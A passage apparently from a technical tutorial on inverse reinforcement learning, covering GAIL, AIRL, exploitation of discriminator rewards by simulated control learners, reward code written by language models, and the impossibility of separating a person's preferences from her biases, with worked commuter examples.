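The learner gets more reward for whichever turn, left or right, it makes too rarely. When it turns left 73% of the time, the two rewards are equal.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using policies trained on the true rewards as demonstrators. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. On a simulated humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

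These comparisons somewhat favour GAIL. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive when given complete demonstrations. GAIL can learn a task from 200 recorded steps of a demonstrator, but the learner may also have to take up to 25 million practice steps of its own.

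### Why no reward is left at the end

For any learner, the best discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_demonstrator(s,a) / [ρ_demonstrator(s,a) + ρ_learner(s,a)].

When the learner succeeds, the two occupancy measures are equal and D is 1/2 everywhere. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 for every action in every state. A constant reward makes all policies that run for the same length of time equally good, so a second learner trained from scratch on this reward would have no reason to turn left at the junction more often than right.

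The rewards from earlier in training do not show what the demonstrator wants either. They reflect how the learner's behaviour differed from the commuter's at the time, so the reward in the first row of the table favours the left turn and the reward in the last row favours the right, although the commuter is the same in both. GAIL therefore recovers a policy but no reward.

### Building a reward into the discriminator

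Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps the game but changes the form of the discriminator so that the reward survives. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)],

where f is a neural network and π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm fills in. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). On average, this is f plus an entropy bonus, so the learner becomes soft-optimal for f.

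D still ends at 1/2 everywhere, which now requires exp(f(s,a)) to equal π(a|s), so f ends as the log of the demonstrator's policy. For the commuter, f is −0.31 for the left turn and −1.31 for the right.

This is the reward that behavioural cloning already provides, and it doesn't carry over to the rebuilt junction. To get one that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

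Here g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h absorbs any potential shaping. At the junction, g has the same value whichever way the commuter turns, so only h can account for her preference. The two turns differ by 1, so h must be 1/0.9 = 1.11 higher on the river road than on the motorway. On each road she has only one available action and takes it with probability 1, so f must be log 1 = 0 there. Therefore g must also be 1.11 higher on the river road. The reward AIRL learns therefore implies that she likes the river, as must the reward learned by any method that assumes a state-only reward.

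### The theorem and its conditions

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every transition rule. They prove that AIRL's state-only reward is disentangled if the true reward also depends only on the state, the recovered reward produces the demonstrator's policy in the training environment, and the environment meets a condition they call decomposability. They also prove that any disentangled reward must be state-only.

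Decomposability holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links carry over, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. In the commuter's trip, the two roads are linked because the junction can lead to either, but nothing links the junction to the office, so the condition fails. It holds in any environment where the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay put in any state.

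A further result is that g equals the true reward and h the true value function, each up to a constant, but this requires every action to have only one possible outcome. For D to end at 1/2, f(s,a,s′) must equal log π(a|s) whichever next state s′ occurs. If an action can lead to either a good state or a bad one, and h measures how good states are, then f changes with the outcome while log π(a|s) does not. The networks can then only approximate this equality, and g need not be the true reward.

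The later paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* cites AIRL as a method that identifies rewards only under strong conditions, such as state-only rewards and deterministic outcomes. Its own procedure can use AIRL to estimate the policy, but it discards AIRL's reward and relies instead on an explicit assumption about the reward, which readers can dispute.

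### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, only one of which gave a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant and produced the best policy under new transition rules. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy it produced under the new rules was barely better than random.

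Two larger tests changed the environment after the reward had been inferred. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other inferred rewards encouraged the learner to take the old, now-blocked path. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" was trained to run forwards, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled two of its front legs so that it could no longer run as before. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

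| What the learner used after the change | Score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-based adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied over | −58.8 |

The trajectory-based method, an earlier proposal, uses a discriminator that classifies whole runs instead of single steps. In the maze, where higher scores are better, it scored about −41 with either kind of reward, while GAIL's copied policy scored −29.9.

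AIRL clearly recovered something that the other methods did not, but the disabled ant still earned less than half of what it could have earned with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also a little unequal, because GAIL's policy stayed fixed while AIRL's learner trained with the damaged body. AIRL could do this only because it had a reward to train on.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, with 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. GAIL scored 1,643. A designer has to choose between a reward that can represent more of what the demonstrator cares about and one that might transfer to a changed environment.

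### How the learner can exploit the discriminator

Kostrikov and colleagues found that the learner can often do better by choosing when to stop than by behaving like the demonstrator, which should be the best strategy in the game as described.

GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is always positive. When D is 0.5, the learner gets 0.69 a step. If the demonstrator finishes the task in 20 steps, a perfect imitator with a discount of 0.99 collects about 12.6 in total, because implementations usually give zero reward once a run has ended. A learner that never finishes collects 0.69/(1 − 0.99), or about 69, as long as D stays at 0.5. The learner therefore collects more reward by wandering among states the demonstrator visited than by completing the task.

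A learner can gain from a detour even when the discriminator correctly identifies it. Suppose the demonstrator drives from home to a bridge and then to the office, while the learner drives to the bridge, goes back home, returns to the bridge and then drives to the office. The leg from home to the bridge makes up half of each record, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The leg from the bridge to the office is half of the demonstrator's record and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The leg back home never appears in the demonstrations, so its reward is zero.

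With those rewards, the learner collects 2.44 on the detour and 1.78 on the direct trip. It would collect more on the direct trip only if the first leg's reward were less than about 2% of the last leg's. If the discriminator stopped updating, the learner could collect about 35 by shuttling between home and the bridge forever.

Some implementations use log D as the reward instead, which is always negative. Every extra step then lowers the learner's total reward, so it gains by ending the run quickly, for example by falling over. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour. Most rewards are therefore negative at that stage, and the learner may again learn to finish early.

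The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5 to train a learner on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to keep moving without falling. Without any demonstrations, the learner reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot to stay upright. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned what the demonstrator was doing.

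Their fix is to add an "absorbing" state, which the agent enters after finishing a run and never leaves. The data marks this state so that the discriminator can recognise it and learn a reward for it as for any other state. If D is 0.5 there too, a finished run is also worth about 69 and the learner has no reason to delay. If the demonstrator usually finishes and the learner does not, D is high in the absorbing state and finishing becomes attractive.

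They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People in virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, but with the fix it quickly learned to imitate the people. The algorithm also reuses the learner's old experience, which cut the practice the learner needed by a factor of ten on average. With a GAIL discriminator, the algorithm still recovers only a policy. The learned reward for finishing corrects a bias in the game and does not measure how much the demonstrator values finishing.

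### When the discriminator uses irrelevant features

A discriminator can also separate the two sets of data by a feature unrelated to the task. Suppose all the commuter's recordings date from June and all the learner's practice drives from December. The discriminator can then classify every example by whether there is snow on the road. D is close to zero for everything the learner does, so no change in its driving raises its reward. The reward AIRL recovers can contain the same mistake, because g may assign a high value to dry roads.

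One remedy is to record both sets under the same conditions or remove the irrelevant features, but this only works if someone knows which features are irrelevant. Another is to penalise the discriminator for telling the drivers apart better than chance at moments that can't reveal how they drive, such as the first second of each trip. If it can tell them apart before they have done anything, it must be using something other than their driving.

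A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can also memorise them, and it then gives a low reward to good behaviour that differs slightly from them. Kostrikov and colleagues add a gradient penalty, which makes memorisation harder by limiting how sharply D can change between similar inputs, though it wouldn't stop the discriminator from using the snow. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole runs overfits easily. On the undamaged ant, it produced a score of 461, against 1,239 for AIRL's step-by-step version.

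### Demonstrations made of text

The usual way to tune a language model on example replies is to train it to predict each next token, which is behavioural cloning. As with any behavioural cloning, small errors can compound as the model generates a reply.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried GAIL as an alternative. The policy generates text, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from the examples. The game was unstable, so they started from models already tuned by next-token prediction and kept that objective as an extra term in the loss. Even so, both GAIL and next-token prediction gave catastrophic results on a news summarisation task when large models were trained with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.1.

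They also adapted a method called IQLearn, which needs no discriminator and no text from the learner. It minimises the following average over the example text:

λ[v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′)]² − log π(a|s).

The last term is ordinary next-token prediction. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward implied by a policy π and a value v for each state under the formula for soft-optimal behaviour. Squaring it penalises large rewards. Setting λ to zero gives standard tuning, so a developer can add the penalty gradually by raising λ from zero.

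On T5, a family of older language models, the two imitation methods together gave small gains over next-token prediction in summarisation and clearer gains in school mathematics. They also offered a better trade-off between accuracy and variety in the replies. Wulfmeier and colleagues considered IQLearn the more scalable option. Unlike GAIL, which gave them only a policy, it also gave them an implicit reward. But the penalty on size helped select that reward from the many that fit the same text, so the reward is not direct evidence of what the writers wanted.

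AIRL's theorem does not apply to text. Adding a token has a deterministic outcome, which suits the theorem, but each text can be reached only from the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they differ in the last token alone, so the theorem's decomposability condition fails. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't narrow the possible rewards either, because the new state contains the token that the model has just chosen.

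### Rewards written as code

The rewards so far are neural networks, and a person can't read one to check whether it depends on snow. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python program that takes a state and returns a number.

GRACE first gives the language model examples of the demonstrator's behaviour and of random behaviour, and the model writes a set of candidate programs. GRACE scores each one with AIRL's objective, so a good program gives high rewards to the demonstrator's states and low rewards to the others. Since a program has no gradient, GRACE improves the set by evolutionary search. It picks a program, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model its code along with states that the program scored incorrectly. The language model rewrites the program, and GRACE keeps the best of the old and new versions.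 Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the highest-scoring program. GRACE can also add that policy's behaviour to the negative examples and search again, which restores the adversarial game.

The table gives average scores on four simulated robots. GRACE has two scores because Sapora and colleagues ran it with two different language models.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
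|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 and 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 and 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 and 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 and 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did worse than both older methods on the humanoid, which has the most sensor readings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long lists of numbers.

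The results look much stronger in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions such as "open the red door". With 8 demonstrations per task, a single GRACE reward for many tasks led to a success rate of 92%, compared with 31% for GAIL with 2,000 demonstrations per task and 95% for the true reward. But the comparison is uneven, because GRACE's programs read a table that lists each object and its colour, while GAIL's discriminator had to work from pictures. For both methods, the experimenters treated only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, because they knew that a run in BabyAI ends when the task is complete.

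In BabyAI the negative examples came from random behaviour, and GRACE never added behaviour from the trained policy. A reward program could therefore get a perfect score without capturing the whole task. For an instruction to open two doors in order, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order. For a task of moving two balls to different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a suitable negative example fixes such errors. A person reading the code could also see what was missing, which would be much harder with a neural network.

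The printed reward code for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 when the displayed time matches the request. A reader can see from the code that the learner gets the full reward without starting the timer, and can decide whether that is what the user meant. The code also assumes one minute if it finds no time in the instruction.

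A comment in the reward code they print for Hopper describes a bonus for negative values of two sensor readings, because the expert's readings are usually negative. But the line below it adds the negative value itself, which lowers the reward. Later lines subtract positive values of the same readings, so the program penalises any departure from zero. Someone who checked the reward by reading only its comments would wrongly conclude that it encourages negative readings.

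## A demonstrator whose way of reasoning is unknown

Every reward inferred so far has depended on a behaviour model that the learner assumed. Real people don't follow these models exactly, so we might ask whether the learner could infer the behaviour model from the record too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot separate what a person wants from how she reasons from behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

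### Pairs of behaviour model and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her behaviour model, which they call a planner. The model takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her skills, habits and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows the environment and the whole policy, so their result is not caused by a shortage of data. For simplicity, their policies always pick the same action in the same state.

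The smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose a commuter at a fork always takes the river road (A) rather than the motorway (B). At least three pairs of a reward and a way of reasoning fit her choice.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A | She takes the road she wants | A |
| B | She always takes the road she doesn't want | A |
| Nothing in particular | She turns left out of habit | A |

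All three pairs make the same prediction for every future morning, but they imply different ways to help her. If the first pair is correct, a navigation program should leave her alone; if the second is correct, it should send her onto the motorway; and if the third is correct, she doesn't care what the program does.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between A and B, and there are only three possible rewards: she prefers A, she prefers B, or she is indifferent. A behaviour model specifies which option she takes under each reward, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models and 24 pairs of a reward and a model. Seeing her take A rules out four of the eight pairs for each reward. If all 24 pairs were equally likely at first, each reward is exactly as likely after the observation as before.

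The theorem generalises this. For any policy π and any reward R, some behaviour model p satisfies p(R) = π. One such p returns π whatever reward it receives. If p is unknown, observing π therefore rules out no reward.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help either. When the city rebuilt the junction in the earlier example, the learner could tell from the commuter's new choices whether she liked the river or the left turn, but only because it assumed she was soft-optimal both times. Without that assumption, a commuter who keeps turning left may like left turns, or she may like the river and not have noticed the roads have changed.

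The learner also can't find a policy that works tolerably under every reward. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would earn. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible. Suppose one road at the fork is worth 1 to the commuter and the other −1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Picking the wrong road for her gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and the learner can't guarantee anything lower.

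### Why simplicity does not pick out the reasonable pair

When several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that takes 20 more bits to describe starts out about a million times less likely.

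Three pairs are easy to build from any policy π, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a behaviour model that returns π regardless of the reward;
- a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for the rest, with a model that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward with its sign reversed, with a model that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

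No compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate pairs. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits. Adding an instruction to apply its behaviour model to its reward gives a program for the person's policy, π. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. If all the added instructions take 100 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits. Those 100 extra bits don't increase with the complexity of the person.

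A similar argument applies to the reward R and behaviour model that we want the learner to find. If we replace R with −R, and the behaviour model with one that treats every reward as its opposite, the two changes cancel. The behaviour is the same and the description is about as long, so a simplicity prior can't distinguish a person who pursues her aims fairly well from one who wants the opposite and fails just as consistently.

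The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair is any further away. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it is consistent with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. If human behaviour comes from a compact set of aims and a compact set of biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might generate it from exactly that pair. The degenerate pairs would then need slightly longer programs, because of the extra instructions.

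Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is not so, but they give evidence rather than a proof. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such differences. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, among people in the same culture, and within one person, so a particular pair contains information about the judge as well as the behaviour. Finally, despite long effort, nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable pair. This is fair evidence that the reasonable pair is complicated, but it doesn't show that the pair is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. Even if the conjecture is false, the pair with the opposite reward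 remains.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also assumes that length is measured in a programming language where the steps that build the degenerate pairs, such as picking the largest number in a list or reversing a sign, add at most a small number of bits c. The theorem would be false, for example, in a language where the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, though designing such a language would require already knowing the reasonable pair. Ordinary programming languages meet the requirement, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

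Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not penalise the habit, because the habit takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero. Limiting only the behaviour model's complexity favours a model that considers only the next action. Requiring the reward and the behaviour model to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but allows a mixture that uses the habit in some states and the constructed reward in others.

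### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The learner cannot learn these from observation. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must already share assumptions of this kind.

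The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. Another might be that annoyance just after an action signals a mistake. If the commuter turns left and swears, a learner that assumes this concludes that she meant to turn right. The data can't confirm the assumption, because the swearing is itself behaviour, and a fixed habit of turning left and swearing would produce the same data.

Knowing how a person reaches her decisions would help us infer her reward more than a longer record of those decisions would. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will beat her. The same choice fits both rewards, though they are exact opposites.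 If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. We would still need to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code.

A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that such assumptions can be simple and still lead the learner to a reasonable reward. If they had to list every human bias, writing them down would be hopeless. Someone still has to choose them, and two people who choose differently may draw opposite conclusions from the same record of behaviour.

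### Learning the behaviour model

Another response is to learn the behaviour model from data, making just enough assumptions that the theorem no longer applies. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong model of her biases might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

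They assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. A demonstrator who consistently pursued the opposite of her reward would also fit this assumption, so they need one of two further assumptions. In the first, the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks. In the second, it knows none of the rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal.

The tasks were random mazes on a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. The behaviour model was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning calculation. It takes a map and a reward and returns the probability of each move. In the first version, the learner trained this network on 7,000 policies with known rewards. It then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward for each of 1,000 further policies until the predicted moves matched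 the demonstrator's.

In the second version, the learner first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour and used it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues programmed six demonstrators. One was optimal. Two valued immediate rewards too highly. Of these, one gave in to any small reward near its route, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier path to avoid it. The fourth saw only nearby rewards, the fifth underestimated the risk of slipping, and the sixth overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that followed a Boltzmann rule. The score was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, and the table averages the scores over the demonstrators in each group.

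| Behaviour model | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network learned with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact near-optimal calculation | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

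Learning the behaviour model gave the best averages, but it barely helped with the demonstrators without noise. For these, assuming optimality did as well, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner can do well in these mazes by finding the best square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators eventually reach that square. The gains were clearest for the noisy versions of the two demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards. With known rewards, their scores rose to about 99, compared with 75 to 77 under the Boltzmann assumption.

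Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation scored 98.1, while the network trained with known rewards scored 86.9. The table supports this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact calculation did badly, and its overall average was lower than that of either learned model.

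The fifth row illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the learner recovered almost none of the reward, yet it was the best predictor of behaviour for all twelve demonstrators. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed in place, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 60 to 64% for the other networks. A learner can therefore predict behaviour well in new mazes even when the reward it has inferred is useless for planning.

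### From behaviour straight to reward

If the learner has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a behaviour model at all. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. One part of the network, f, summarises a set of recorded runs τ. Another part, g, takes the summary and any state s and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

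[g(s, f(τ)) − R(s)]²

over many tasks with known rewards R. The labelled states need not appear in the recorded runs. A learner can therefore find out what reward a state carries even if no demonstrator ever went there.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network's prediction approaches the average reward of everyone in the training population who would behave that way. Suppose 80% of the drivers with a certain record value the river at 1 and 20% value it at −1. The network then predicts 0.6 for a new driver with the same record. Sending her along the river is right four times out of five, and no method could do better on average from that record alone. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough and perfectly trained, that the labelled states cover the whole environment, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

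The result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in which the learner has no way to tell which pairs of behaviour model and reward are likely. Here, the learner can see from the known rewards how often each kind of behaviour goes with each reward.

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, or pick up an object and place it at a point. Schwarzer and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations bad. In the "hard" set, the arm drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. In the "gesture" set, it reached towards the place where the object should go but never picked the object up. The learner trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In the table, a score of 1 means the arm or object was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it was on average no closer to the goal than when it started.

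| Task and demonstrations | Supervised reward inference | True reward | Best of cloning, GAIL and AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, hard | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| Pick and place, hard | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Pick and place, gesture | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

An arm that circles the mirror image of its goal is much like the commuter who wants B and always takes A. The learner could infer the goal because it had seen many other arms make the same error when it knew their goals. It did worse when random movements hid the goal, since training can't restore information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The last column shows the results for methods that treat these demonstrations as competent. The comparison is unfair to those methods, because they had no tasks with known rewards to learn from.

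The method needs many labels. The full training set for each experiment contained 12.8 million. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the score on the hard demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for pick and place. When the labelled states did not include places the arm later explored, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks, and a policy trained on it would settle at one of them instead of at the goal.

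Predicting the right action instead of the reward was less fragile. With 80 tasks and 10,000 labels per task, it scored 0.74 on pick and place, compared with 0.50 for reward inference. But somebody has to know the right action in every labelled state, and the learner has to start again if the environment changes.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran their method on Shah and colleagues' mazes, using 5,000 policies with known rewards for training and 2,000 to choose the best version of the network. The method came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and did at least as well on each as the version of the older method that uses known rewards. This suggests that the earlier limit came from the planning network rather than the idea of learning biases from known rewards.

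### Where the known rewards come from

Both sets of experiments were run in simulation. The researchers wrote the reward functions and programmed the demonstrators to pursue them, so the labels for the known rewards were correct. Rohin Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that the version with known rewards was "unrealistic in practice" but useful for building intuition.

In some human activities, the reward is almost known. Rawat and Rust describe a server in a sport such as tennis, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If economists treat that reward as known and restrict the form the server's beliefs can take, they can infer what the server expects to happen after each choice. But they still have to assume that the server cares only about winning.

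A researcher could create a known reward by paying people, but they may care about more than the payment. Suppose the river is worth 1 to the commuter and she follows the soft-optimal rule with β = 1, so she takes the river road on 73% of ordinary mornings. A researcher then offers her 2 for taking the motorway. The motorway is now better by 1, and she takes it 73% of the time. If the researcher assumes she cares only about the payment, he will attribute to carelessness some of the trips she makes because she likes the river, and will estimate β at 0.5. If he then uses that estimate to interpret her ordinary mornings, he will conclude that the river is worth 2 to her, twice its true value.

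The researcher could also ask her what she wants. But her answers are also behaviour, and using them as labels requires a model of how people report their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their own values. Schwarzer and colleagues list ratings, facial expressions and comparisons between outcomes as possible sources of labels, and regard learning from such estimated rewards as an open problem. With each of these sources, converting a person's reaction into a number again requires a normative assumption.

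### Whether a learned behaviour model carries over

Correct labels on some tasks help with other tasks only if the person reasons the same way in both. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people use rules of thumb that are specific to one kind of task. The commuter may be overconfident about parking and cautious about motorways. Supervised reward inference has no explicit behaviour model, but it makes the same assumption by requiring new behaviour to come from the training distribution. A network trained only on arms that circle the mirror image of the goal would probably place a competent arm's goal on the wrong side.

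A demonstrator's beliefs may not carry over to new conditions even if its method of reasoning does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour reveals its world model, or its picture of how its environment works. Several world models can fit the same behaviour and imply different actions once conditions change. A commuter who always avoids a bridge may believe that it is slow or that it is unsafe. If a sign announces that the bridge is now quicker, her response will depend on which she believes.

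Such a failure is hard to detect from behaviour in the new tasks. If the commuter stops making a mistake that the learner has come to expect, the learner can attribute this to a change in what she wants. The direct check is to collect known rewards for the new kind of task too, which involves the same difficulties as before.

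## A demonstrator who departs from the assumed model

A woman leaves home planning to eat a healthy lunch at a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses walks like this one to show what happens when a learner assumes the wrong model of behaviour.

They explain her walk by hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The coefficient k measures how impatient she is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is 55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes, she prefers the $100. The discount γ never produces such a reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same factor for every step of delay.

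Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and lunch at the café is worth 12. The café is six minutes away, and she passes a doughnut shop after four minutes. Another branch is three minutes away in a different direction. With k = 1 per minute, the discounted value of lunch when she leaves home is 12/7 = 1.71 and that of a doughnut from the nearer branch is 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop on the way, the discounted value of a doughnut is 6 and that of lunch, still two minutes away, is 12/3 = 4.

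A learner that doesn't allow for such reversals has to treat this walk as random error, because no preference explains it. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch. Evans and colleagues then considered three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Their model, which inferred her preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together, gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

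They also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is barely distinguishable from an even split. The people and the model agree mainly in that both are unsure. In another experiment, 120 people saw her choose the café twice and then stop for a doughnut, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. These experiments use human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative is a priority for later work.

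### False beliefs that look like preferences

When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the walker knew, temptation became a less common explanation than her beliefs or tastes. She might, for example, never have heard of the nearer doughnut shop. In another walk, she took a long route to the café, past a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

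The commuter could mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose she gets no reward from the river, but believes that the motorway takes 27 minutes when it really takes 20. With β = 0.5 and a reward of −1 per minute, she takes the 25-minute river road on 73% of mornings. A learner that assumes she knows the true times infers that the river is worth 7 minutes of driving to her. A navigation program that acts on this will send her along the river every day and add five minutes to each trip. If somebody told her the true time, she would take the river road on only 7.6% of mornings.

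One remedy is to treat the demonstrator's beliefs as another unknown. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for beliefs about what each action does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that learning these beliefs explicitly made the inferred reward more accurate. They give the example of a person steering a robot arm with unfamiliar controls, whose clumsy movements can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. As with any attempt to learn the behaviour model from data, the learner still needs some assumption to separate what the demonstrator believes from what she wants.

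### Which errors each model tolerates

No behaviour model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors make the inferred reward wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) formalised this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the behaviour model the learner assumes and g the rule the demonstrator really follows. The demonstrator's true reward R* produces the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*).

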